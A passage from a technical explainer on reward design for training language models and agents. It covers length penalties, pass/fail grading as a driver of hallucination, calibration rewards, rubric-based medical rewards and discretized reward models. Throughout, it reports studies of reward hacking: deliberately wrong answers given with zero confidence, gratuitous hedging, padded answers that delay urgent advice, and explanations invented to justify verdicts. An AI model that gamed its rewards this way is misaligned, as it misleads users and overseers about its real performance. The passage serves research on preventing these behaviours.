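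Li and colleagues call this kind of incentive a shortcut. Adding a length term to the reward means the model can earn more by writing less, whether or not the answer improves. In their experiments, additive penalties lowered the task reward at every weight they tried. Their alternative, GR³, is the multiplicative rescaling from the earlier table. Under GR³, a wrong answer earns 0 at any length, so the model in the example would average about 0.15 by trying and 0 by giving up.

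If every answer in a group is correct, the answers again differ only in length, so Li and colleagues discard those groups. They also choose $\alpha$ so that a top-scoring answer of average length almost never gets a negative advantage. With the 7-billion-parameter model, GR³ scored 60.1% on AIME 2024 at 7,923 tokens, compared with 57.1% at 11,079 tokens for ordinary GRPO. The GR³ model was more accurate than the truncation-trained model, but its answers were more than twice as long, so the comparison doesn't show that one penalty is better at the same length.

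A relative penalty can also reduce accuracy. Li and colleagues tested an S-shaped penalty that divides an answer's extra length by the standard deviation of lengths in its group. Answers to easy problems have similar lengths, so a few tokens can change the reward greatly. Ten extra tokens add 23% of the maximum penalty if the standard deviation is 10 tokens, but only about 0.1% if it is 2,000. At the higher of two penalty weights, the model's score on the easier problems fell to 60.5%, compared with 87.2% under ordinary GRPO, while its score on AIME 2024 stayed about the same. When asked to rotate a complex number by 90 degrees, the model wrote one garbled line of working and got the answer wrong.

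The clearest gaming in the study came from a smooth reward with no length penalty. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a chat model, using a reward model that tended to favour long answers. The average answer on one test grew from 737 to 1,993 tokens, while the length-adjusted win rate fell from 40.1% to 33.9%. With GR³, the win rate rose to 44.1% and answers averaged 859 tokens.

They also tried applying the length penalty only to chat answers whose score passed a threshold. Every threshold they tested led to lower task rewards than ordinary GRPO and to shorter answers than the original model's. They attribute this to the discontinuity at the threshold. An answer that just passes the threshold becomes subject to the penalty, so it can earn less than a slightly worse answer, as with the step weights in the second section.

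## Pass/fail grading of language-model answers

Most of the length rewards above start from a threshold reward that gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer of "I don't know" normally earns 0 too, so a model that is unsure loses nothing by guessing.

### When a guess is worth making

Suppose a model's best answer to a question has probability $p$ of being right. Answering earns $p$ on average and "I don't know" earns 0, so answering is better whenever $p > 0$. This is the gambling incentive from the second section, since the model gives up a certain 0 for a small chance of passing.

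If a wrong answer loses $L$ points, answering earns

$$p - (1-p)L$$

on average. This is positive only when $p$ is above $L/(1+L)$. A designer who wants the model to answer only when its chance of being right exceeds $t$ should therefore set the penalty to

$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

| Required chance of being right, $t$ | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average reward for answering at $p = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|
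| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

The designer can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving 1 for a right answer, $t$ for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer.

Small differences in how often models guess can change which one looks better. Suppose two models can both correctly answer 60 of 100 questions, and a guess at any of the others has a 10% chance of being right. The model that leaves the others unanswered scores 60, and the one that guesses scores 64 on average. If each wrong answer loses 3 points, the first still scores 60, but the second averages −44.

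### The argument about hallucination

Hallucinations are plausible false statements that a language model presents as fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) explains them in two stages and attributes only the second to pass/fail grading.

In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a large collection of documents. Any such model can also be used to classify statements, by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above some cut-off and as an error otherwise. If nothing in the training data separates the true statements from the false ones, this classifier makes mistakes, and Kalai and colleagues prove that the model must then generate false statements too. The share of errors in its output is, roughly, at least twice the classifier's error rate. For a birthday that never appears in the training data, the classifier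 can do little better than guess at random, so the model will nearly always state a wrong date if it states one.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" shows that, in a simplified setting, the rate of hallucination should be at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The proof assumes the model is calibrated, meaning roughly that its probabilities match how often things occur in the data. Later training can make the model less calibrated, and a model that always replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate.

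The second stage explains why later training doesn't remove the problem. Of the ten influential benchmarks Kalai and colleagues examined, nine mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may give an admission of ignorance less credit than a helpful answer containing errors. Developers choose data, methods and models partly by these scores, so they favour models that guess.

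*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last column is calculated from the paper's figures.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

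On accuracy alone, o4-mini beats GPT-5-mini, although it gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. Any penalty above about 0.08 per wrong answer would reverse the order. When the researchers told both models that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini answered almost everything and scored 21.8%, against 20.2% for o4-mini. Less than 10% of its extra answers seem to have been correct, so it had mostly been right to decline those questions.

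The researchers propose an "open rubric", which states the scoring rule in every question. (The 2025 version misprints the penalty for $t = 0.75$ as 2, which would encourage guessing whenever the chance of being right is above two thirds.) They tested open rubrics on four leading models with a simple method of reducing hallucinations, in which the model answers twice, checks whether its answers agree, and declines to answer if they don't.

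| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated: before and after | Score with a stated penalty of 1: before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.22, 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.14, 0.17 |

A developer would reject the method for all four models when looking only at accuracy, but adopt it for all four when using the penalty. The method's benefit depends mostly on that penalty. It also helped all four models when the researchers applied a penalty of 1 without telling them. With a stated penalty of zero, it helped slightly, but only because the researchers changed it to pick the better of the two answers instead of declining.

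The models declined to answer more often as the stated penalty rose, but not often enough. Without the extra check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better to decline every question.

### How much of hallucination is due to grading?

It is easy to prove that accuracy scores favour guessing, but much harder to establish the further claim that this is an important reason why models hallucinate. A benchmark doesn't train a model, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the work, acknowledges that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. Benchmarks can influence models only through developers' decisions or through training rewards that use the same scoring.

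Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the incentive explanation. They argue that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, only continues patterns of text and has no access to the world, so it can't detect when it lacks a fact, and no reward can give it that ability. They propose instead an outside program that checks each claim against a structured database and blocks those that fail. They report that this prevented every false answer in their tests.

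Ackermann and Emanuilov are right that a reward can't supply a missing fact, and a good database helps with the questions it covers. But "I don't know" is also text, and training can make it more likely in some situations than in others. They also accept that a model could learn to decline as a pattern. GPT-5-mini's behaviour suggests that this can be useful, since it was right on 43% of the questions it chose to answer and on far fewer of the rest.

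Another objection comes from the theory of computation. In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) prove that for any list of models a computer could generate, there is some task on which every model in the list fails. They construct the task by choosing a question for each model and making the correct answer differ from that model's answer. They also show that any model must be wrong infinitely often about whether computer programs eventually stop, a problem that no algorithm can solve in general.

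These theorems limit how often a model can be right, but they don't set a minimum on how often it must state something false. The first proof would count "I don't know" as a failure, and the second requires a yes or no answer to every question. A model that can decline to answer could avoid false statements, but it would leave many questions unanswered. Mohsin and colleagues themselves list pass/fail grading as a separate source of hallucination.

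The most direct evidence on the incentive account concerns invented references. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) asked models at several stages of training 900 questions about law, science and medicine. Fabrication rose from 4.8% in the pretrained models to 56.7% after further training. Asking for citations increased fabrication by 47.8 percentage points more in the further-trained models than in the pretrained ones. To rule out a simple effect of length, Naboulsi compared this request with one for a longer answer, and the request for citations still produced more fabrication.

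However, Naboulsi had also predicted, before collecting any data, that further training would increase fabrication most where inventing a reference was most tempting. This didn't happen with the original twelve models or after three more were added. A model that has only learned to follow instructions might also produce references whenever someone asks for them. Because the study also never changed the reward, Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven.

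The review *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) also treats it as a hypothesis that rewards favour answering over refusing. It recommends randomly assigning different rewards to training runs, then measuring false answers, useful answers and needless refusals on the same questions. Needless refusals are included because a model can eliminate false answers by refusing every question.

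### Averaging over thresholds

A penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for wrong answers discourages guessing, but the model still switches abruptly from abstaining to answering when its confidence passes $t$. With $t = 0.75$, a model that is 76% sure answers just as it would if it were 99% sure, and the user can't tell the two cases apart. One solution is to ask the model for a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1 along with its answer, and average the reward over all possible thresholds.

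For a single threshold $t$, let the reward be $1-t$ for a right answer and $-t$ for a wrong one whenever $c$ is at least $t$. If $c$ is below $t$, the model counts as having declined and gets 0. This is the earlier penalty scheme with every payment multiplied by $1-t$, so the break-even chance is still $t$. A confidence of $c$ passes every threshold from 0 up to $c$, so the average reward for a right answer is

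$$\int_0^c (1-t)\,dt = c - \frac{c^2}{2}$$

and for a wrong answer it is

$$\int_0^c (-t)\,dt = -\frac{c^2}{2}$$

Let $y$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Doubling both rewards, which doesn't change the incentives, gives $2c - c^2$ and $-c^2$, and one formula covers both:

$$R = y - (c-y)^2$$

This reward is correctness minus the squared error of the stated confidence. The squared error, called the Brier score, is a standard way to grade weather forecasts and other predictions.

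A model maximizes this reward on average by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is $p$ and the model states $c$, the undoubled reward averages $pc - c^2/2$. Its slope with respect to $c$ is $p - c$, so it peaks at $c = p$. A model with a 30% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.045 by saying 30%, 0 by saying 0%, and −0.2 by saying 100%. At the peak the average reward is $p^2/2$, which rises with $p$, so the model should also give the answer most likely to be right.

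Averaging removes the step, as drawing the threshold at random does in the second section. But the answer itself is still graded pass/fail, so a nearly correct answer earns the same as an absurd one given with the same confidence.

### Training models to state their confidence

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on this reward. They used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs, but for two thirds of the questions they had removed one or both of the relevant ones so that the model would often lack the information it needed.

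Calibration error was measured by grouping answers with similar stated confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with its accuracy. An error of 0 means that the two match in every group, so answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time.

| Training reward | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other tests | Calibration error, six other tests |
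|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness minus squared error | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The pass/fail model's calibration error on HotpotQA equals its error rate, as one would expect from a model that assigns near-certainty to every answer. The same is true on the other tests. Its calibration on HotpotQA improved during training, but apparently only because more of its answers were right.

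The confidence reward fixed most of this with little or no loss of accuracy. On mathematics problems it also reduced calibration error, from 0.26 under the pass/fail reward to 0.10. Its error on unfamiliar tests was still large, at 0.21. Damani and colleagues also trained a separate model to predict whether the pass/fail model's answers were right. This approach did almost as well on unfamiliar tests, with an error of 0.24, but it required a second large model.

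Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, first trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics problems with a random threshold $t$ stated in each prompt, and deducted $t/(1-t)$ for wrong answers. The model learned to refuse more often, but the stated threshold barely affected its behavior. It refused even when $t$ was 0 and a guess could only help, so its accuracy often fell below that of a model trained with ordinary pass/fail grading.

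Wu and colleagues blame the noise that random thresholds add to training. The size of the penalty may also have contributed, since it is 1 at $t = 0.5$ but 99 at $t = 0.99$. If a model ignores the threshold, its average penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit, so it does better to refuse unless it is certain. GRPO rescales the rewards within each group of answers, which would reduce this effect but might not remove it.

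Averaging over thresholds before training worked much better. The researchers measured how much a model's ratio of right to wrong answers improves when it declines to answer below a confidence threshold, averaged over all thresholds. They report the logarithm of the improvement. On BeyondAIME, a set of hard mathematics problems, their small model scored 0.806 and GPT-5 scored 0.207. If these are natural logarithms, the ratio improved by factors of about 2.2 and 1.2.

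The measure compares each model with itself, so this result doesn't mean that the small model gave fewer wrong answers than GPT-5. It does suggest that a model can learn to recognise its mistakes without becoming much better at the task. On SimpleQA, which was unlike its training problems, the small model's calibration error was similar to that of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it answered far fewer questions correctly.

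The researchers also found that the critic in PPO, the network that predicts future reward, gave fairly good confidence estimates by itself. With a pass/fail reward, the expected reward is the chance of being right, so the critic learns to estimate that chance. A developer who already trains with PPO can therefore get a confidence estimate without asking the model for one.

### When a wrong answer earns more

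A reward for calibration can also give a model a reason to answer wrongly on purpose. Suppose the reward is only the negative squared error of the model's stated confidence, with nothing for a correct answer. A model that has a 50% chance of being right and states a confidence of 50% loses 0.25. If it instead gives an answer it knows is wrong and states a confidence of 0, it loses nothing.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking and work out which rewards allow it. One family in their study multiplies the squared error by a weight $k$:

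$$R = y - k(c-y)^2$$

An honest model earns $p - kp(1-p)$ on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 always earns 0.

| Chance of being right | Honest answer, $k=1$ | Honest answer, $k=2$ | Deliberately wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.04 | −0.12 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.16 | −0.08 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0 |

Doubling the weight on calibration ($k=2$) makes a perfect optimiser give up on every question it has less than a 50% chance of getting right. For any $k$ above 1, it gives up when its chance is below $1 - 1/k$. The reward has no step in $c$, but the agent still abandons hard tasks, which is the behaviour derived for thresholds in the second section.

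Tan and colleagues prove a general test for rewards that depend on whether the answer is right and on the stated confidence. The reward for a right answer must never fall as confidence rises, and the reward for a wrong answer must never rise. The two must also change at rates that make honesty optimal. Finally, at a confidence near 0, the reward for a right answer must be at least as large as the reward for a wrong one. In the family above, those last two rewards are $1-k$ and 0, so $k$ can't be more than 1.

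Rewards based on the logarithm of the stated confidence, which are common in statistics, fail this last condition. The logarithm falls without limit as confidence approaches 0, so a right answer given with very low confidence earns far less than a wrong one, even with a fixed reward added for correctness.

The study also shows that any weighted average of the earlier penalty schemes passes the test, as long as no threshold has a negative weight and the average is finite. Conversely, every reward that passes is such an average plus a fixed payment for each outcome, with the payment for a right answer at least as large as the one for a wrong answer. Giving threshold $t$ a weight of $1-t$ produces the squared-error reward. Giving all thresholds equal weight produces $c$ for a right answer and $c + \ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one, which penalises confident mistakes much more heavily than the squared-error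 reward does.

Ordinary pass/fail grading gives a model no reason to answer wrongly, but it also gives the model no reason to report its confidence honestly, because the model earns the same reward whatever confidence it states.

Damani and colleagues had trained models on some hackable rewards without finding clear evidence of hacking. Tan and colleagues did find it, in experiments on HotpotQA and two collections of mathematics problems. Some models answered selected questions wrongly or declined them to be accurate about their own failure, while rewards that passed the test were resistant to this. A designer can check a proposed reward with a few lines of algebra, which takes much less work than discovering the problem after training.

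### Checklists of pass/fail criteria

Many tasks, such as giving medical advice, have no single correct answer, so developers often grade responses with a rubric, a list of criteria that a second language model marks as met or not met. The reward is usually the weighted share of criteria met, which makes it a sum of small threshold rewards.

If all the criteria have the same weight, reminding a patient to drink water earns as much reward as correctly deciding that the patient needs an ambulance. The reminder is far easier to produce, so a model can raise its reward fastest by meeting the easy criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested this by training Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and scoring its answers on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. It measured coverage with a detailed rubric like those used in training, and appropriateness with criteria written by doctors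 and not used in training.

| Model | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on the sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Trained on grouped criteria with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |

The model trained on the sum wrote answers four times as long as before. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", it replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria, one of which required that the answer not bury the referral in text. In another case, it wrote more than 2,000 characters before advising the user to call an ambulance.

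Length alone doesn't explain the decline, because shortening the answers by 42% left appropriateness about the same. Changing the weights of the criteria didn't prevent the decline either. The training data doesn't seem to be the cause, since a model that imitated example answers from the same source scored higher than the untrained model.

Grouping the criteria and giving credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, with the criteria's original wording unchanged. The full method also gives each group a failure clause, such as "delays urgent care", which cancels the group's credit if it applies.

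Grouping criteria changes which improvements raise the reward most. Suppose a group contains one hard criterion that the model meets 30% of the time and two easy ones that it meets 50% of the time each, all independently. In a simple sum, raising any of these rates by 50 percentage points adds 0.5 to the average reward. If the reward is instead 3 when the answer meets all three criteria and 0 otherwise, the same improvement adds 0.375 for the hard criterion and 0.225 for an easy one. The criterion that fails most often becomes the most valuable to improve. The drawback is that large groups of hard criteria almost never produce any reward. If the model meets each of three independent criteria 10% of the time, it meets all three in only one answer in a thousand.

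The researchers also measured the incentives without training, by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recording how the reward changed. A paraphrase raised each reward by about 1 point, so changes of that size mean little.

| Edit | Sum | Groups | Groups with failure clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a specific item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
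| Remove the most important advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

Under the summed score, mentioning an extra item more than makes up for leaving out the main advice. But grouping alone hardly increased the penalty for removing that advice, perhaps because many of the untrained model's answers already failed the relevant group and so had no credit to lose. This may also help explain why appropriateness ended well below its starting point of 54.1 even with the full method.

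The damage depended on the subject. Two judges who saw only the answers, not the rubric, both preferred the untrained model in medicine, one in 66% of comparisons and the other in 94%. Both preferred the trained model in writing and dialogue, and they disagreed in science. Summing criteria seems most dangerous when one decision matters more than everything else in the answer. All these judges were language models, so the results don't show how much the changes would matter to patients.

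### Reasoning that earns no reward

A pass/fail mark for the final answer also doesn't depend on how the model reached it. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, trained models at Meta to decide whether posts and accounts broke the company's policies. They prompted the models to work through the policy step by step and then give a verdict. When the reward depended only on whether the verdict matched the correct label, the explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. Many contained almost nothing before the verdict, and accuracy soon stopped improving.

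Liu and colleagues call this reward hacking, but explanations that led to the same verdict earned the same reward, whatever their length. In mathematics, as the previous section noted, the same kind of reward tends to lengthen the working. With a yes/no verdict, the model may gain little from extra steps, so even a slight bias in the training method could shorten its explanations. The researchers suspected such a bias and changed how they normalised rewards to reduce it.

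The shorter explanations also made factual errors appear to become rarer during training, mainly because the model was making fewer factual statements. Models that had first learned from written examples kept their structured explanations, but made more factual errors as training went on, because they produced plausible reasons to fit the verdict. Liu and colleagues added rewards for the explanation's format, its length and how well it applied the policy, using a language model to judge the last. They report that this made the explanations more faithful and the verdicts more accurate.

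## Experiments in which steps reduced reward hacking

In many of the harmful cases so far, a flat reward gave the same value to outcomes that the designer wanted to distinguish, such as a loose box and a tight one. A flat reward can also be useful when the designer wants the policy to ignore the differences between outcomes. Researchers have used steps for this purpose in learned reward models, navigation tasks, a flying robot and a language model that searches for answers.

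### Equal answers with unequal scores

The question "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019" has several right answers, because the tournament includes singles and doubles. *Discretizing Reward Models* lists the scores that Skywork V1, a widely used reward model, gave to different names:

| Answer | Correct? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | Yes | −1.3 |
| Barbora Strýcová | Yes | −1.7 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | Yes | −8.2 |
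| Juan Sebastián Cabal | Yes | −15.4 |
| Jack Sock | No | −18.8 |
| Robert Farah | Yes | −19.3 |
| Martina Hingis | No | −21.9 |

A policy trained on these scores gains 18 points by switching from Farah to Djokovic, although both answers are right. It gains only 3.4 points by switching from Sock, a wrong answer, to Cabal, a right one.

The researchers use two measures to separate these faults. Discriminative ability is the chance that the better of two answers scores higher by more than a tolerance $\epsilon$:

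$$D(\epsilon) = P\big(r(a) > r(b) + \epsilon \mid a \text{ is better than } b\big)$$

Specificity is the chance that two equally good answers score within $\epsilon$ of each other:

$$S(\epsilon) = P\big(|r(a) - r(b)| \le \epsilon \mid a \text{ and } b \text{ are equally good}\big)$$

With a tolerance of 3 points, Skywork V1 has a discriminative ability of 83% on the Wimbledon question but a specificity of only 25%. Most tests of reward models use pairs in which one answer is better, so they measure discriminative ability but not specificity.

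### Why a threshold can beat a perfect ranking

Suppose answers are either good or bad, and good answers score one unit higher on average. Each answer's score also contains an error, spread evenly between −0.5 and +0.5, that depends on something irrelevant such as its style. Every good answer then outscores every bad one, so the ranking is perfect. But two good answers almost never get the same score, so a policy can still raise its reward by learning the style that scores higher.

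Treating small gaps as ties helps only up to a point. In this model, $D = 1 - \epsilon^2/2$ and $S = \epsilon(2-\epsilon)$:

| Scoring | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw, tolerance 0 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Raw, tolerance 0.1 | 99.5% | 19% | 59% |
| Raw, tolerance 0.67 | 78% | 89% | 83% |
| Pass/fail, threshold halfway between the two averages | 100% | 100% | 100% |

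According to the study's theorem, the average for raw scores never exceeds 5/6, while a well-placed threshold reaches 100%. But if the designer puts the threshold at the average score of the good answers, half of those answers fail, and both measures drop to 50% for pairs that involve good answers.

Real errors are rarely this simple, so the researchers also prove a version for normally distributed errors, under which some bad answers outscore good ones. The table shows the results for a pair with one good and one bad answer when the errors have a standard deviation of half a unit.

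| Scoring | Good answer higher | Tie | Bad answer higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 92% | 0% | 8% |
| Pass/fail, threshold halfway | 71% | 27% | 2.5% |

The threshold turns most of the wrong rankings and many of the right ones into ties. Specificity rises to 73%. The researchers prove that the average of the two measures is still higher with the threshold, whatever the size of the errors, as long as the tolerance is smaller than the gap between good and bad. That average weights both measures equally, but a designer who mainly needs to find the single best answer may weight them differently.

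### Grouping scores by their uncertainty

In practice nobody knows where the quality levels lie, so the researchers estimate how uncertain each score is. They run the reward model four times on each answer, each time randomly switching off 2% of its units, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout. They use the standard deviation of the four scores as the uncertainty.

For each pair of answers, they then calculate the probability that the two scores really differ by less than a set amount (10 points for Skywork V1). Answers can share a group only if this probability is above 80% for every pair in it. The lowest group gets the lowest whole-number reward, the next group gets one more, and so on.

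Suppose every score in the Wimbledon table has a standard deviation of 2. The scores of Djokovic and Hsieh are 6.9 points apart, and the probability that they really differ by less than 10 is 86%, so they can share a group. For Djokovic and Cabal, who are 14.1 points apart, the probability is only 7%. The method ends with Djokovic, Strýcová and Hsieh in an upper group and Cabal, Sock, Farah and Hingis in a lower one. Farah no longer scores below Sock, but the grouping also removes Cabal's lead over him.

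The researchers used RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, and tested the method on its questions with several right answers. They compared it with a simpler step, a pass/fail threshold at the median score. Each table cell gives discriminative ability, then specificity.

| Reward model | Raw scores | Grouped scores | Median threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99%, 42% | 97%, 53% | 68%, 60% |
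| Skywork V2 | 98%, 45% | 96%, 50% | 67%, 60% |
| GRM | 97%, 41% | 83%, 79% | 67%, 59% |
| ArmoRM | 93%, 35% | 85%, 56% | 66%, 59% |

The median threshold does badly because it fails about half the answers to every question, even when most of them are right. Grouping does much less harm, but it still lowered GRM's score from 83% to 35% on the benchmark's own accuracy measure, which requires every right answer to outscore every wrong one.

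### Training on the grouped scores

To see whether grouping reduces gaming, the researchers built a reward model with a known fault. They trained it on pairs of answers. In 80% of the pairs, the preferred answer followed the instructions and the other didn't. In the remaining 20%, the answers were equally correct, and the preferred one contained hedging words such as "possibly".

A policy trained on the raw scores followed instructions better at first, then got worse as its hedging increased. When answering one riddle with "casino", it eventually added "possibly" to one clause after another. With grouped scores, the policy hedged less and kept its ability to follow instructions. Clipping, which limits the most extreme scores, worked when only 10% of the pairs favoured hedging but failed badly at 20%. It leaves in place the small differences between ordinary answers that grouping removes.

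They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model, with real reward models and GRPO. They tried a weak and a strong KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from the original model. The table shows accuracy on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, averaged over three runs. The model scored 47.2% before training.

| Reward model | Weak KL penalty: raw, grouped | Strong KL penalty: raw, grouped |
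|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0%, 49.6% | 51.9%, 52.6% |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1%, 47.8% | 51.6%, 33.4% |
| GRM | 39.5%, 45.9% | 48.5%, 49.0% |
| ArmoRM | 19.1%, 38.0% | 20.8%, 45.1% |

Grouping helped most where training on raw scores had made the model worse than it was before training. With ArmoRM, grouping prevented much of this decline, but the model still ended up worse than it started. These results are what we would expect if grouping mainly reduces reward hacking.

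Across three tests, the researchers count 10 of 24 comparisons as improvements and none as a significant loss. With only three runs each, that isn't strong evidence of safety. The drop from 51.6% to 33.4% counts as insignificant because one failed run made the spread between runs very large. In that run, the model answered the worked examples in the prompt instead of the actual question, a failure that also occurred with raw scores. Grouping made training about 15% slower.

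*Echo-N1* (2025), a study of empathetic conversation, gives some independent support. Its reward models estimate the probability that a response is better than a reference answer. For one of them, the researchers compared a continuous reward with a discrete one. The discrete reward gave better results and delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it. The researchers argue that people find it natural to judge which of two answers is better, but rarely think in exact probabilities.

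### Tiered rewards

Steps in a reward model remove unwanted differences between answers' scores. In navigation tasks, designers also have to choose the height of each step. *Tiered Reward* (Zhou, Raman and colleagues, 2022) sorts a task's states into tiers, such as hazards, ordinary states and goals. States in the same tier get the same reward, and better tiers get higher rewards.

A reward that ranks states in the right order can still favor a worse policy. In a small grid with a goal and a square of lava, the researchers drew 1,000 random rewards that ranked lava below ordinary squares and ordinary squares below the goal. For 90.5% of these rewards, some other policy was better than the one with the highest return. By any given time, it was at least as likely to have reached the goal and no more likely to have reached the lava, and at some point it was strictly better.

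One such reward gives −1 for lava, −0.9 for each step on an ordinary square and 0 for the goal, with a discount factor of 0.9. If moves always succeed, an agent beside the lava gets a total of −1.8 by stepping in and −2.4 by walking three steps to the goal. The agent does better by stepping into the lava because the penalties for ordinary steps add up, even though each is smaller than the penalty for lava.

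Time in a mediocre tier can also be too attractive, as it was with the water tank's hourly bonus in the third section. Suppose an agent earns 1 for every step in an ordinary state and a single payment of $G$ when it reaches the goal, which ends the task. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying in the ordinary tier forever is worth $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. Reaching the goal after $t$ steps is worth

$$10 + 0.9^t\,(G - 10)$$

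| Steps before reaching the goal | Return if $G = 5$ | Return if $G = 12$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 11.8 |
| 5 | 7.0 | 11.2 |
| Never | 10 | 10 |

When the goal reward $G$ is 5, the agent does best never to reach the goal, even though $G$ is five times the reward for an ordinary step. When $G$ is above 10, reaching the goal is always worthwhile, and reaching it sooner is always better.

Zhou and colleagues' rule for three tiers is therefore

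$$r_{\text{hazard}} < \frac{r_{\text{ordinary}}}{1-\gamma} < r_{\text{goal}}$$

They prove that under this rule, no other policy can beat the optimal one in the sense described above. The proof uses the formula from the example, in which a later arrival at the goal lowers the return and a later arrival at a hazard raises it. The designer needs to know only which states belong in which tier, not how actions change the state. But the rule doesn't settle trade-offs, such as whether a 5% better chance of reaching the goal justifies an 8% higher chance of hitting a hazard.

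With more than three tiers, all rewards are zero or negative. The penalty for one step in any tier must exceed the total penalty for staying in the next tier up forever, so the gaps between rewards grow very quickly. In the version published in 2024, Zhou and colleagues show a six-tier grid whose rewards, from the goal down, are 0, −0.1, −2.1, −42.1, −842.1 and about −17,000.

Agents with tiered rewards learned faster than agents that received −1 at every time step until they reached the goal. They usually also learned faster than agents that received the same tiers in potential-based form. More tiers generally helped, but in one task with image inputs, using more than five slowed learning. The researchers had scaled all the rewards to lie between −1 and 0, which left the upper tiers so close to 0 that the learner could hardly tell them apart. None of these comparisons included a reward that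 rose smoothly towards the goal, so they don't show that tiered rewards work better than smooth ones.

### A penalty that starts past a threshold

Jin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Aerial Manipulation via Contextual Contrastive Meta Reinforcement Learning*, trained a four-rotor drone to pick up objects with a hook and deliver them. Sudden changes in its commands make real flight less stable, so they penalised changes between consecutive actions. For a single control, the penalty is

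$$\lambda\,\max\!\big(0,\; |a_t - a_{t-1}| - 0.12\big)$$

where $a_t$ is the action at step $t$ and $\lambda$ is the penalty's weight. Changes of up to 0.12 cost nothing, and larger ones cost more the further they go beyond it. The penalty therefore has a flat region and a kink, but no notch.

The researchers tested this in simulation on the first part of the task, hooking the object's handle. With the threshold, the drone learned the task at penalty weights of 0.02, 0.2 and 2. Without it, the drone learned the task only at 0.02, and training later became unstable. At the two higher weights, its actions were very smooth but it didn't complete the task.

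The sizes of the rewards explain this result. The drone can earn at most 0.6 per step for bringing the hook to the handle. With a penalty weight of 2 and no threshold, changing one control by 0.1 at every step subtracts 0.2 per step, a third of that maximum, and changing it by 0.3 subtracts all of it. A drone early in training, which rarely gets near the handle, therefore does better by hardly changing its commands. With the threshold, a change of 0.1 carries no penalty, so the drone can practise gentle manoeuvres.

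The drone's speed penalty had the same form, with a threshold of 0.8 metres per second. In a real flight, the drone averaged 0.803, compared with 1.097 for a policy trained without the penalty. An average so close to the threshold is consistent with the earlier prediction that agents move to the edge of a penalty-free zone. But the drone spent 30% of the flight above 0.9, so a penalty of this form wouldn't be enough to enforce a hard safety limit.

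### Paying for good habits only when the answer is right

Designers of language-model rewards often want good working habits as well as right answers. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model that answers questions by searching Wikipedia text. Its reward was the sum of five terms. The main term was F1, a score from 0 to 1 for how well the words of an answer match the reference answer. Another rewarded grounding, the presence of the answer's words in the retrieved text. The other three penalized too many searches, repeated searches and badly formed commands.

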